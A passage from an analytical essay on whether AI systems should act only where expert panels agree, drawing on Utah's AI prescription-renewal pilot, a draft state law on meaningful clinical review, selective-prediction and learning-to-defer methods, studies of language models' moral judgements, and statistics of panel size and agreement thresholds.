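The dispute shows that the choice of panel can change the outcome. Eleven of the board's 14 members (79%) signed the letter, so a 75% threshold would have stopped the pilot if the board had been the panel and the question had been whether to suspend it. The state instead measured agreement among physicians who reviewed individual renewals, and got a much more favourable result. Both groups have relevant expertise, but the reviewers know more about how the system handles actual requests, while the board is more independent of the company and was considering the whole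 programme.

The board is only advisory, so its agreement could not settle the matter, and other experts disagreed with it. Mello called the pilot well designed, with several protections for patients, though she had concerns about how it might expand. The state has since set up a working group with the board. According to the group's slides, State of Utah's *AI in Clinical Medicine*, there is still no framework for judging the competence of such systems, defining what they may do, or overseeing them.

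Doctronic's main defence is that delay also harms patients. In Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing*, Doctronic's founders blame 125,000 deaths a year in the United States on people not taking their medication as prescribed. Faster renewals could prevent only some of these deaths. Co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, which would be about 37,500 deaths, but his figure includes people who can't afford their medicine. According to the state's early status report, there was not yet robust evidence of benefits. The argument about delay is a good reason to run a trial, but the trial has to measure whether patients miss fewer doses.

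### More pilots and a draft law

Utah has expanded the programme while these questions remain open. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reported on 6 October that the state had approved three more pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review. Three days later, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reported that the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health had signed on.

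The state's FAQ now covers two other companies that renew prescriptions, Legion Health and August AI, and two whose systems assess patients. Nolla Health's system may diagnose mild acne and treat it with approved creams and similar products. Expect Fitness may screen symptoms and provide physiotherapy exercises. Results from prescription renewals are weak evidence about these last two systems, because a renewal continues a clinician's earlier decision, while a diagnosis starts from the patient's symptoms.

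On 24 November the Office published a draft law for the 2027 legislative session, prepared with state representative Dave Shallenberger. Nonalgorithmic's article explains that the draft divides clinical AI into three classes. An assistive system takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides to act. A directive system acts before a provider reviews the case, but must follow an approved protocol. An integrated autonomous system diagnoses, treats or prescribes drugs with no "meaningful review".

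For a review to count as meaningful, a licensed provider must evaluate the particular output for the particular patient before it reaches the patient, with the power to change or reject it. The draft names five practices that do not qualify:

- checking only a sample of outputs
- checking an output only once the patient has received it
- making sure that the software worked or the paperwork is filled in, without judging the output itself
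- letting an output go ahead unless a clinician stops it
- giving a clinician too many outputs, too little time or too little information to judge each one

Under this definition, neither the retrospective checks in phase 2 nor the monthly samples in phase 3 would be meaningful review. Even phase 1 might not qualify for patients whose physician lacks the records needed to judge the renewal. The definition is useful because it stops a company from describing a system as supervised when a doctor sees only a few of its decisions.

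The draft would still allow directive and autonomous systems (phases 2 and 3) to operate under temporary agreements like Doctronic's. Under the current rules, these agreements can last 12 months, with up to two 12-month extensions. Unless lawmakers change those limits or create a permanent licence, even a system with an excellent concordance rate would eventually have to return to full review or stop.

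Under the draft, anyone who controls a system that acts before a clinician reviews its output, including the developer, could also face a malpractice claim as a health care provider, and no temporary agreement could waive that liability. This would go further than the Office's demand in May that Doctronic remove a malpractice disclaimer from its terms of service.

Liability would give Doctronic a reason to look for mistakes that its own physicians had accepted, since an injured patient could sue even if the concordance rate was high. But a lawsuit comes only after an injury, and patients may never learn that a renewal caused it. The draft might also give clinicians less reason to look for mistakes. It presumes that a clinician who acts on a mistaken AI output met the standard of care if they could not reasonably have detected the error from what the system showed. That is fair to a doctor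 who had no way of knowing, but it could also make agreeing with the system the safer choice.

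## Language models asked to recognise contested moral questions

For now, Utah has physicians review Doctronic's renewals one at a time. No panel could review every moral question that a widely used AI system encounters, so under the agreement rule the system would have to predict whether experts would agree. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, are the obvious candidates because they can read a description of almost any case. Developers have two standard methods for choosing which cases a system should hand over, but neither measures moral disagreement.

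### Selective prediction

In selective prediction, a system acts only when it is confident enough. The developer trains a model on past cases, and the model scores its confidence in each answer from 0 to 1. The developer then tries different minimum scores on cases the model has not seen, measuring the share of cases answered (coverage) and the accuracy of those answers. The developer picks the minimum that best balances the two, and the system abstains whenever its score is lower.

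Raising the minimum reduces coverage, but it doesn't always improve accuracy. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, proves that accuracy never falls if, and only if, the answers in any band of scores are no more accurate on average than the answers above that band. An invented set of 100 cases breaks this condition:

| Confidence score | Cases | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
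| 0.9 or above | 30 | 24 | 80% |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 40 | 36 | 90% |
| Below 0.7 | 30 | 15 | 50% |

Acting on every case gives 75% accuracy. A minimum of 0.7 raises accuracy to 86%, with 70% coverage. Raising the minimum to 0.9 lowers accuracy to 80% and coverage to 30%.

Doku tested the idea on film ratings, online shopping and hospital triage. Ranking by confidence helped when the main problem was too little data, as with a new user who has rated few films. It was unreliable when tastes had changed. In those cases, a score based on the number of past ratings broke the condition as often as abstaining at random did, because old ratings, however many, are a poor guide to current tastes. Expert verdicts can also go out of date, as doctors' views on telling patients they have cancer did.

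Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, applied a form of selective prediction to kidneys from deceased donors in the United States. The organisation placing a kidney normally offers it to patients in a fixed order. If it expects the kidney to deteriorate before anyone accepts, it can skip ahead. The system estimates the probability p that a patient will accept within the first 100 offers. Wrongly keeping to the list costs 1, because the kidney may go to waste, and wrongly skipping ahead costs β, because it is unfair to the patients passed over. The average costs are therefore 1 − p for keeping to the list and βp for skipping ahead, so skipping ahead is better when

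p < 1/(1 + β)

The system acts only if its whole margin of error lies on one side of this line. With β set to 0.5, which puts the line at two-thirds, it decided on 93.5% of the 21,574 test kidneys and deferred the rest.

This coverage is high, but it doesn't mean that experts agree about 93.5% of kidneys. Pollack and colleagues answered the moral question themselves when they chose β, which sets how bad it is to pass over patients compared with wasting a kidney. For a kidney with a 60% chance of early acceptance and a small margin of error, the system skips ahead if β is 0.5 and keeps to the list, with no less confidence, if β is 1.

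### Learning to defer

Learning to defer also accounts for how well the person receiving the case would do. The developer collects past cases with the correct answers and the answers people gave. A model learns to predict the correct answer. Another part of the system, often trained at the same time, learns whether the model or the person is more likely to be right, and passes the case to the person if the person is. The developer can add a penalty for using the person's time, so that the system doesn't hand over a case for a tiny gain in accuracy.

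Letting a model keep the cases where it is more likely than a person to be right makes sense when someone can check the answer later, such as whether a scan showed a tumour. For a moral question, a developer would probably have to treat the majority's verdict as correct, and the method could then do the opposite of what the agreement rule requires. Suppose a panel splits six to four on one kind of case and is unanimous on another. A panel member picked at random matches the majority 60% of the time on the divided cases and every time on the unanimous ones. A model that predicts the majority's verdict correctly 70% of the time on the divided cases and 95% on the unanimous ones would keep the divided cases and pass the unanimous ones to a person. If the method also penalised using the person's time, the model could keep both.

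Selective prediction has a related weakness, because a model's confidence estimates how likely it is to be right by whatever standard its developer chose. If surveys consistently find that 55% of ethicists approve of something, a model can be almost certain that most of them approve, even though the question is contested. A model can also be unsure about an unusual drug interaction on which every pharmacist would agree.

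Several recent experiments show why it is a bad idea to measure agreement by asking a model the same question many times and treating the answers as votes. A developer using this method would count nine matching answers out of ten as 90% agreement.

### Who gets the kidney

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave language models 14 choices that people had already faced in surveys. In each, two patients need the only available kidney. The patients may differ in age, how much they drank before diagnosis, or how many dependants they have. Nine of the choices involve only one of these differences, and the other five involve several, such as a choice between a 55-year-old drinker with two dependants and an 18-year-old who has none and doesn't drink. Nine models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each answered the full set 60 times. All nine are well behind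 the best models of late 2026.

People chose the less popular patient in 17% of their answers, while the models went against their own usual choice in only 0.2% to 6.2%. A developer who treated one model's repeated answers as if they came from a panel would therefore have found about 94% agreement or more on average, compared with 83% among people.

In another set of scenarios, taken from the study that asked people the same kidney questions in ten sessions, the models matched human judgement where over 90% of people typically agreed. Where people were divided, most models often favoured the patient the majority had not chosen.

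Dickerson and colleagues then added the option to flip a coin. The models almost never chose it. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more often than the others, but still much less often than people did. Replacing the coin with "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference. Two models flipped the coin almost every time when the researchers greatly increased the randomness of their output, but they also began producing gibberish.

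An earlier survey shows how often people take this option. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, asked 15 similar questions, letting one group flip a coin and making another choose:

| Answer | Had to choose (60 people) | Could flip a coin (62 people) |
|---|---|---|
| More popular patient | 83% | 62% |
| Less popular patient | 17% | 8% |
| Flip a coin | Not offered | 30% |

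The result of the agreement rule depends heavily on whether people can remain undecided. Average agreement is well above a 75% threshold when they have to choose and well below it when they don't. McElfresh and colleagues give the example of two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. People overwhelmingly favour the lighter drinker when they have to choose, but most would rather flip a coin if they can. A panel forced to choose would therefore report a strong consensus based on a difference that most of its members don't think should decide the matter.

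People sometimes flip a coin even when the patients don't seem equal to them. Among people who could have flipped a coin but chose a patient, the more popular patient received 89% of the votes, compared with 83% in the group that couldn't flip a coin. If people flipped coins only when the patients seemed equal, these percentages would have been about the same. McElfresh and colleagues tested several explanations in a larger survey, including that both patients deserve the kidney or that each has some advantage over the other, and none fitted everybody. A panel should record people's reasons for flipping a coin, because someone who doesn't want to "play god" might object to a machine choosing at all.

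### What fine-tuning changed

Dickerson and colleagues also tried fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a small set of examples. They used McElfresh and colleagues' larger survey, in which 132 people each answered 40 questions. They trained four small open models on each person's first 30 answers, then had the models predict the last ten. When a coin flip was among the possible answers, fine-tuning raised the best model's accuracy from 45% to 66%. A simple decision tree fitted to the same data reached 64%.

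Before fine-tuning, none of the models ever flipped the coin. Afterwards they often did, but more than 60% of their coin flips came on questions where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the questions where the person had flipped the coin. A system that abstained whenever these models flipped the coin would abstain on many questions that people found easy enough to decide, and would act on most of the questions that people found too hard.

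The test was hard, though, because each person in the survey answered a different set of questions. The models therefore had to predict whether one particular person would hesitate, which is partly noise. Predicting how a panel would divide might be easier, because some of the noise averages out. This can't be tested with the same data, since no question had a group of undecided answers to compare.

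The researchers also gave larger models 20 of a person's decisions and asked them to predict that person's next 20. The examples helped little, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 61% to 57% when the person had to choose. A small neural network trained on the same 20 decisions reached 82%. DARPA's work on matching a system to one expert raises the idea of simulating a panel from many medics' profiles. For that purpose, fitting a simple model to each panel member looks more promising than asking a language model to imitate them all.

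### The spread of human judgements

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) took 1,618 everyday dilemmas from an internet forum where people describe a personal conflict and readers judge their behaviour. They had a model reword each post, then dropped any that it still recognised as coming from the forum. The remaining dilemmas had about 32 human judgements each. The researchers asked each of ten models about a dilemma as many times as people had judged it, then compared the share of "acceptable" answers from the model with the share from people. If 60% of the human judgements and 90% of a model's answers were "acceptable", the gap would be 30 percentage points.

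The average gap was 25 points for the best models and 22 when the researchers mixed answers from different models. Gaps were small where nearly everyone agreed, but in the most evenly divided dilemmas they reached about 34 points for OpenAI's GPT models and 30 for the mixed panel.

Some of this pattern is arithmetic. A model that always sides with the majority will have almost no gap when people are unanimous and a gap of 50 points when they are evenly split. When people split 50–50, a 34-point gap means that the model's more common answer made up about 84% of the total. For the mixed panel, it was about 80%. If a developer counted the answers as votes, both would pass a 75% threshold on questions where people are evenly divided.

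The models also gave a narrower range of reasons than people did. Ten values, led by autonomy and care, accounted for 82% of the values in the models' explanations, while people's ten most common values accounted for only 35% of theirs. When Russo and colleagues gave the models sets of values drawn from what people had said about similar topics, the match between the models' and people's judgements improved by 64%. Models can apparently produce a more realistic spread of opinion when given information about how people differ, but a developer would have to collect it first.

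There is some evidence on the other side. In *EvalMORAAL* (2025), the best models' scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.90 with moral attitudes in two international surveys. But a model can match the average opinion in each country without correctly estimating how much people differ. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) used the same two surveys and found that models underestimated disagreement between cultures, especially about sex and family. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) found that models simulating survey respondents exaggerated how common the main opinion within a group was. Underestimating disagreement is the more dangerous error for the agreement rule, because the system then acts when it should abstain.

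### Clinicians and philosophers as the panel

Most of these studies compare models with ordinary people, whereas the agreement rule relies on experts. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a proper test. In it, 25 US physicians, working alone, answered 50 dilemmas. Each dilemma, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient against their will, had two medically reasonable options. The physicians' agreement was low (Fleiss' kappa of 0.24), and in 24 of the 50 cases neither option had more than 70% support. Twelve models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered each case ten times.

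The typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the cases. On average, models' answers varied no more on cases that divided the physicians. The correlation between a model's variability and the physicians' disagreement averaged −0.005, and no model's was higher than 0.29. When the researchers removed the instruction to choose, about 99% of responses still recommended one of the options.

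Recommending something may have been reasonable. Chandak and colleagues wrote the cases to have no obvious third option and to make delay difficult, and a patient in that position may well want advice. But a system following the agreement rule would have had to abstain on nearly half of the cases, and the models' behaviour did not show which ones.

*Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* shows that asking several models doesn't solve the problem. On 44 cases about patient autonomy, a panel of physicians agreed well with one another (kappa 0.77), and so did three language models (0.73). But the models' agreement with the physicians' consensus ranged from 0 to 0.32, so a developer who used the models as the panel would have found a different consensus from the physicians'. After the researchers adjusted the models to match the physicians, the kappas rose to between 0.73 and 0.82. This shows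 that models can learn a consensus that exists, which is easier than recognising when there isn't one.

Research involving philosophers has mostly tested models' moral reasoning. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) compared models with nine professional philosophers on 12 scenarios. For *MoReBench* (2025), 53 experts in moral philosophy helped produce checklists of what a good answer to a dilemma should consider. None of this work tests whether a model can predict how evenly a panel of ethicists would split, and no published study seems to have done so.

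### Predicting disagreement directly

A developer could apply the agreement rule by training a model to predict what share of a panel backs the most common verdict, instead of predicting the verdict itself. The training data would be the panel's votes on several hundred varied cases, with "undecided" as an option. The model would act only if the predicted share exceeded the threshold by more than the margin of error, so a prediction of 80%, give or take ten points, would not pass a threshold of 75%. The developer would then test the model on new cases and count how often it predicted agreement when the panel was divided, because overall accuracy could hide this error if most cases were easy.

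Language models probably have enough knowledge to make a good start on recognising contested moral questions. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) asked models to write checklists for 100 of the MoReBench dilemmas. The leading models' checklists included 84% to 89% of the content of the philosophers' checklists, although the same models' ordinary answers had covered only 68% to 72%. The models' checklists also included many relevant points that the philosophers had left out. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) found that models readily point out that moral dilemmas have no universally accepted solution, but still choose one if the question requires it. The models in Chandak and colleagues' study also usually mentioned values on both sides, then recommended one option very consistently.

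These results suggest that models' knowledge of moral disagreement has little effect on their choices, and that this is a bigger problem than a lack of knowledge. It would therefore be sensible to ask the model about disagreement separately and use its answer to determine whether the system acts.

A cheaper method is to simulate the disagreement. *OMIT the Action* (2026) has a language model answer as five kinds of moral philosopher, including a utilitarian, a Kantian and a care ethicist, and treats differences between them as a sign that a choice is difficult. This could help find cases to show a real panel, but it is a poor replacement for one, because it gives each theory equal weight however many ethicists accept it, and because people who hold the same theory often disagree about a case. Simulated experts may also be too uniform. In *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025), the average answers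 of simulated philosophers of science were similar to those of real ones, but the simulated answers varied less.

Some fields already have the votes that such training would need. *Performance of large language models in ambiguous treatment scenarios* compares models' answers with the votes of an international panel on early breast cancer, and the models' first choice matched the panel's on 54% to 64% of questions. Those questions are clinical, but an ethics panel could publish its votes in the same way. Many committees publish only their final recommendation, which leaves out who disagreed.

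### How people respond when a system abstains

Abstaining on one case can change how people treat the system's advice on the next. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested this with a series of personal finance decisions. Some participants had an AI adviser that always gave a recommendation. The others had one that sometimes abstained, and they knew it advised selectively. The researchers chose the abstentions at random and kept the quality of the advice the same for both groups, so any difference came from the abstentions. Participants never learned whether they or the AI had been right.

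When the system sometimes abstained, people who considered themselves knowledgeable accepted more of the advice they did receive, while others tended to accept less. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the difference to mental effort. Confident users tire of comparing every recommendation with their own opinion, and abstentions give them a break, whereas less confident users are left with a hard decision and no help. Among those who considered themselves knowledgeable, abstention also reduced the usual decline in acceptance over repeated decisions.

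This is encouraging for the agreement rule if the users are doctors and the advice is good. But greater acceptance doesn't mean better judgement. If a system in a pilot like Utah's abstained more often and its physicians then questioned fewer of its recommendations, the concordance rate would rise even if the recommendations were no better. The results for less confident users are a reason for caution about systems that deal directly with patients. A patient who hears that experts disagree may want the disagreement explained more than they want a referral.

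The experiment does not show whether the reason for abstaining matters. Its participants were making financial decisions, and the explanation "experts disagree about what is right here" could affect people differently from a general policy of advising selectively. Researchers could test this by varying the explanation given for the same abstentions.

### Developers' rules on contested questions

AI companies already write rules for how their models should handle contested questions, but these rules limit what a model says more than what it does. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution, which it uses to train its Claude models. By default, Claude should not volunteer opinions on hot-button political issues. The constitution ties this reticence to questions on which reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. This resembles the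 agreement rule's test, with informed people as the panel and no numerical threshold. But Claude can still help with such a question, for instance by setting out the best arguments on each side.

OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, took a similar approach in its 2025 versions. When a topic has several significant viewpoints, the model should describe them fairly and give each one attention that reflects its acceptance and the evidence for it. To do this well, a model has to estimate how widely people hold each view, the kind of estimate that models got wrong in the studies above.

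Both companies limit models' actions mainly in other ways. Under the Model Spec, a model working as an agent must stay within the scope its user has agreed to and control side effects. Anthropic's constitution puts great weight on not undermining human oversight and has firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. As Chandak and colleagues point out, it also tells models to weigh values such as people's autonomy and protection from harm, the values that divided the physicians in their study.

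The constitution does give moral consensus some role in limiting actions, because under it Claude should keep to conventional behaviour and respect basic norms that most people share, such as those against murder and exploitation. The agreement rule goes further and forbids acting where there is no consensus. The difference is large in practice, since most contested choices don't violate any norm that nearly everyone accepts. A model following these documents could decline to give its opinion on whether younger patients should get kidneys first, and still sort a list of patients by age if a hospital asked.

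## What an agreement threshold would allow and what it would cost

The agreement rule depends on case-level agreement, which is the share of a panel that gives the most common verdict on a case. The examples discussed so far report this share less often than their headline figures suggest.

| Who judged | What they judged | Main measure | Largest share behind one verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five ethicists (GenEth) | 28 short dilemmas | Matches with the system, 88% | 100% on 17 dilemmas, 80% on 5, 60% on 6 |
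| The three UK committees studied by Angell and colleagues | 18 research applications | Kappa, 0.29 | 100% on 11 applications, 67% on 6, 33% on 1 |
| 15 UK committees (exercise 19) | A herbal medicine trial | Count of opinions | 60% |
| 20 UK committees (exercise 20) | A study of sleep boxes | Count of opinions | 75% |
| 12 UK committees (WHEAT) | A trial with opt-out consent | Count of final decisions | 75% |
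| 50 US animal committees, two per protocol | 150 protocols | Raw agreement, 21% | 100% on about 32 protocols, 50% on about 118 |
| 14 US research sites | Whether one project must document consent | Count of sites | 79% |
| 154 people at a meeting of ethics consultants | Seven invented patients | Survey answers | 93% on one patient, with wide variation on the other six |
| 824 US bioethicists | General moral questions | Survey answers | From 59% on assisted dying to 87% on abortion |
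| 25 US physicians | 50 clinical dilemmas | Fleiss' kappa, 0.24 | Over 70% on 26 dilemmas, 70% or less on 24 |
| Doctronic's physicians | Renewals that an AI system recommended | Concordance, 91% | Not measured |
| 64 military medical staff (In the Moment) | AI systems' triage decisions | Preference for the aligned system, 85% | Not measured |
| No panel (ASIMOV) | Simulated weapons | Difficulty scores | Not measured |

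Only the last column is directly relevant to the agreement rule. It is empty for Utah and the two military programmes because none of them published several experts' independent verdicts on the same case. The other rows are hard to rank, partly because some count individuals and others count committees, and committee members may be much more closely divided than the committees themselves.

### Moving the threshold

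A threshold of 75% would let a system act on WHEAT (9 of 12 committees) and on exercise 20 (15 of 20), but not on exercise 19 (9 of 15). At 80%, the system would have to abstain on all three. WHEAT and exercise 20 would each miss the higher threshold by one committee.

The two cases that pass at a 75% threshold would also have allowed different actions. The system could have approved WHEAT, but in exercise 20 it could only have given a provisional opinion.

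With a small panel, many thresholds are equivalent. With three committees, the share that agrees can only be 33%, 67% or 100%, so any threshold above 67% requires unanimity. For the 18 applications in the second row, coverage is 61% whether the developer sets the threshold at 70% or 95%. With five experts, a threshold of 75% has the same effect as one of 80%.

Coverage also depends on what the experts are asked. In *From risk classification to clinical action*, a study of AI advice on preventing diabetic foot ulcers, five clinical experts judged the same 20 cases. All five agreed on every patient's level of risk. When they voted on whether and how to refer the patients, they were unanimous on only 11 cases, and at least four agreed on 15. At a threshold of 80%, a system could therefore have classified every patient but made a referral decision for only three-quarters of them. These questions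 were clinical, but a developer could similarly raise coverage on moral questions by asking the panel to describe a case rather than decide what to do about it.

The five experts then resolved all their disagreements before anyone used their answers to grade the AI systems. That is sensible for a clinical test, but it would be a mistake under the agreement rule. A developer who saw only the final answers would find consensus on all 20 referrals, although at least one expert had initially disagreed on nine of them.

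In one of Utah's newer pilots, physicians must agree with Legion Health's system on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic would miss both thresholds even with its higher figure of 97%. Legion's agreement rate, like Doctronic's, is an average, so a system could pass even if physicians disputed every request of one rare type.

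### How many experts a panel needs

A small panel can be unanimous by luck. If 80% of all experts hold some view, the chance that five experts picked at random all hold it is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A five-person panel would therefore be unanimous on about a third of the questions that divide the profession this way.

The five ethicists who tested GenEth were unanimous on 17 of 28 dilemmas. If exactly 80% of ethicists had held the majority view on every dilemma, the panel should have been unanimous on about nine. Seventeen is too many to explain by chance, so agreement among ethicists is probably well above 80% on some of the dilemmas, but five answers per dilemma are too few to tell which ones.

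To find out how many experts are enough, call the share that the developer wants to establish s. If the true share were only s, a panel of n experts would all hold the view with probability sⁿ. Unanimity is convincing evidence of a larger share when this probability is 5% or less:

sⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ log 0.05 / log s

For a share of 90%, this gives 28.4, so 29 experts must all agree before the developer can be 95% confident that at least 90% of all experts do. A similar calculation gives the panel size needed when one member dissents.

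| Share of all experts to establish | Panel needed if everyone concurs | Panel needed if one member dissents |
|---|---|---|
| At least 75% | 11 | 18 |
| At least 80% | 14 | 22 |
| At least 90% | 29 | 46 |
| At least 95% | 59 | 93 |

Most of the panels in the first table are too small to meet any but the lowest of these standards. WHEAT's 12 committees could have established 75% agreement only by voting unanimously. If they were a random sample, a nine-to-three vote is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 43% to 95%. The survey of ethics consultants did much better on the one patient about whom 93% agreed, because 154 people answered. That case was also easy, since the patient's written instructions and the family both favoured stopping treatment.

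All these calculations assume that the developer picks experts independently and at random. Developers are more likely to recruit through a few hospitals or universities, where colleagues have trained together and discussed the same cases. Survey statisticians allow for this by dividing the size of the panel by

1 + (k − 1)ρ

where k is the number of experts from each institution and ρ is how closely colleagues' answers resemble each other, from 0 (no more than strangers' answers) to 1 (identical). Thirty experts, six from each of five hospitals, would seem to be enough to establish 90% agreement. If ρ is 0.3, they are worth only 12 independent experts, which is too few to establish even 80%.

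Random selection would fix this problem, but not the related problem of a profession whose members nearly all share a background. Twenty-nine randomly chosen animal researchers would accurately represent the views of their profession but not those of anybody else. Hansen and colleagues found that animal researchers held most of the seats on the animal committees in their study and chaired 93% of those committees. They also cite research in which members from outside the institution felt intimidated or ignored. *Evaluating the effectiveness of clinical ethics committees*, a review of how hospitals assess these committees, mentions a similar worry that consensus within a committee may just reflect a lack of diversity.

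Some countries deal with this by reserving seats. Hansen and colleagues report that animal welfare experts and people from outside the institution must make up half of each animal committee in Sweden and a third in Australia. A developer could do the same and report each group's vote separately. If 90% of the researchers and 40% of the outsiders approved of an action, an average of 65% would be much less informative than the two figures.

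### Hard cases and ordinary work

Most of these studies used hard or disputed cases, so they probably understate how often experts agree in ordinary work. GenEth's test used only dilemmas. Gale and colleagues wanted to see how committees would respond to four unusual features of WHEAT. Trace and Kolstoe call the herbal medicine trial in exercise 19 particularly contentious. For the study of 25 physicians, the researchers wrote dilemmas that would each have two reasonable answers.

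Angell and colleagues chose their applications by type of study and applicant, not by difficulty, but only one of the committees' 54 decisions was favourable. *Can an ethics officer role reduce delays in research ethics approval?* covers 24 UK committees that received more than 1,400 applications in 2012 and 2013. These committees gave a favourable opinion to between 26% and 33% of applications, depending on the year and the group of committees, presumably at the first decision. The difference may partly reflect changes in practice, since Angell's data were about eight years older. But it suggests that Angell's sample contained too few applications that a committee would simply approve, and those are probably the ones on which committees agree most.

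Agreement may also vary by type of study. In Angell's results, the three committees were unanimous on five of the six studies that only measured something, four of the seven that used qualitative methods such as interviews, and two of the five that changed patients' care. These numbers are tiny, but if the pattern held in a larger sample, a single coverage figure for "research applications" would be misleading, because the system could act least often on the studies that affect patients most.

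Experts can disagree about ordinary work too. In *Reliability of protocol reviews for animal research*, Plous and Herzog (2001) took each committee's latest protocols, controversial or not, and had a second committee review them. The two committees' decisions were unrelated.

The selection of cases can also make a system look better than it is. When Utah announced its pilot, Deseret News (2026) reported Doctronic's statement that its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time. That figure apparently referred to urgent-care appointments. In the pilot, where the system had a different job, the figure was 91%.

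A developer can correct for selection by drawing cases at random from a log of everything people ask the system to do, including requests that nobody found difficult. A simple random sample would contain few rare or dangerous cases, so the developer should include extra cases of those types and then weight each type by how common it is. Suppose 90% of requests are routine and 10% are unusual, and a panel judges 50 of each. If 49 of the routine requests and 20 of the unusual ones reach the threshold, then 69 of the 100 requests in the sample qualify. Coverage in real use would be much higher:

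0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 40% = 92%

The developer should publish the 40% figure along with the 92%, because a system could look almost fully autonomous and still have to hand over most requests that raise a serious moral question.

### The cost of abstaining

Abstaining has consequences too, and good evidence about them is scarce. The delay seems modest in UK research review, where Gale and colleagues waited a median of 14 working days (range 4 to 33) between a committee's meeting and its final decision.

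American researchers have described much longer delays. *The institutional review board is an impediment to human research* cites a study of the quality of cancer care. Boards at Harvard, RAND and the National Cancer Institute had already approved the study, but local boards at 20 of the 65 participating institutions required changes to the protocol, which led to delays of more than a year. Local review of a Parkinson's disease trial cost more than $100,000 and produced no substantive changes to the protocol. About three-quarters of the changes to the trial's consent form were standard institutional wording. These are bad examples selected by a critic, and they show lost time and money rather than harm to people.

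How much a delay harmed patients would depend on what the research found. According to WHEAT's application, the gut disease the trial was meant to help prevent affects about 500 very premature babies a year and kills about a third of them. Suppose the trial showed that one of the two feeding practices prevented a tenth of cases. Each year of delay would then have meant about 50 more cases and 17 more deaths, and a delay of 14 working days about three more cases and one more death. If the trial found no difference, the delay would not have harmed patients.

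In Utah, physicians judged that about nine in every 100 requests had been sent to them needlessly. The published agreement rates don't show how long those patients waited or whether any missed a dose. Utah could measure both quite easily, and until it does, nobody can say whether the system abstains too often.

WHEAT showed that the disagreement remains when an AI abstains, because the person who takes over usually comes from the same divided group. If experts split 75% to 25%, two of them picked at random will disagree 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 37.5% of the time.

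Defenders of the rule can reply that a person is more than another vote, because a person can answer questions, listen to the patient and be held responsible for the result. Research review provides some evidence for this reply. One WHEAT committee accepted opt-out consent after the researchers sent it more data, and Trace and Kolstoe cite an earlier study in which researchers who attended the review meeting were more likely to get a provisional opinion instead of a refusal. In hospitals, the AMA expects ethics consultants to tell patients about a consultation and seek their agreement to take part.

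The strength of the reply depends on how well cases are handed over. English committees set aside about 45 minutes for each study, which leaves time for questions. A doctor with a long queue of escalated requests and no contact with the patients would have little advantage over the system, apart from being accountable. Conversational AI systems can question patients too, so accountability is probably the strongest part of the reply.

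A simple formula shows when handing over is worthwhile. Let m be the chance that the majority's verdict is wrong and h the chance that the person who takes over decides wrongly. L is the harm done by a wrong decision and D is the harm done by waiting. Following the majority costs mL on average and abstaining costs hL + D, so acting is better when

m < h + D/L

Suppose a 75–25 split among experts means that the majority is wrong a quarter of the time. A randomly chosen expert would be right when agreeing with a correct majority or disagreeing with a mistaken one, which happens 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5% of the time. That expert would be wrong more often than the majority, so the system should act on the majority view instead of leaving the decision to the expert, even if waiting did no harm. But if talking to the patient cut the expert's error rate to 10%, the system should abstain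 unless waiting did more than 15% as much harm as a wrong decision.

The formula's weak point is m, the chance of a moral mistake, because nobody can infer it from a vote, as the 1961 consensus on hiding cancer diagnoses showed. The formula also leaves out the Andersons' main concern, that a machine shouldn't take sides in a genuine moral dispute at all. Someone who shares that concern could count taking sides as an added harm of acting, but would have to say how large that harm is. Otherwise no amount of harm from waiting could justify letting the system act.

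### A workable version of the rule

A developer could put the rule into practice in six steps. Researchers or regulators have carried out versions of steps 1, 2, 3 and 5, but never all four together. They have only partly carried out step 4, and they have not carried out step 6 in any of the cases.

1. **Define the types of case.** RAND's panels have done this for medical procedures, and Utah now assesses each group of drugs separately. The developer also needs a reliable way to sort new cases into the types.
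2. **Sample real cases.** The developer draws them at random from the system's actual work, with extra cases from rare or dangerous types. Plous and Herzog's study of animal committees came closest. Doctronic's physicians reviewed every renewal in the first phase, which avoids selection altogether but gives only one or two opinions per case.
3. **Poll a panel blind.** At least 29 experts from several professions and institutions judge each type independently, without seeing the system's answer or each other's. They can answer "undecided", and they say which options they rule out as well as which they prefer. The WHEAT committees didn't know that anyone was comparing them, and RAND's experts give their first ratings alone at home. Utah's reviewers see the system's decision before they give their own.
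4. **Set the threshold in advance, by the stakes and the cost of waiting.** If a person would decide wrongly 10% of the time, and a vote is a fair guide to the chance of a mistake, the formula above gives a threshold of 90% when waiting is harmless and 75% when waiting does 15% as much harm as a wrong decision. Utah fixed numbers for Legion Health in advance, and made them stricter for the phase with less supervision. No case has set an agreement threshold by weighing the cost of waiting.
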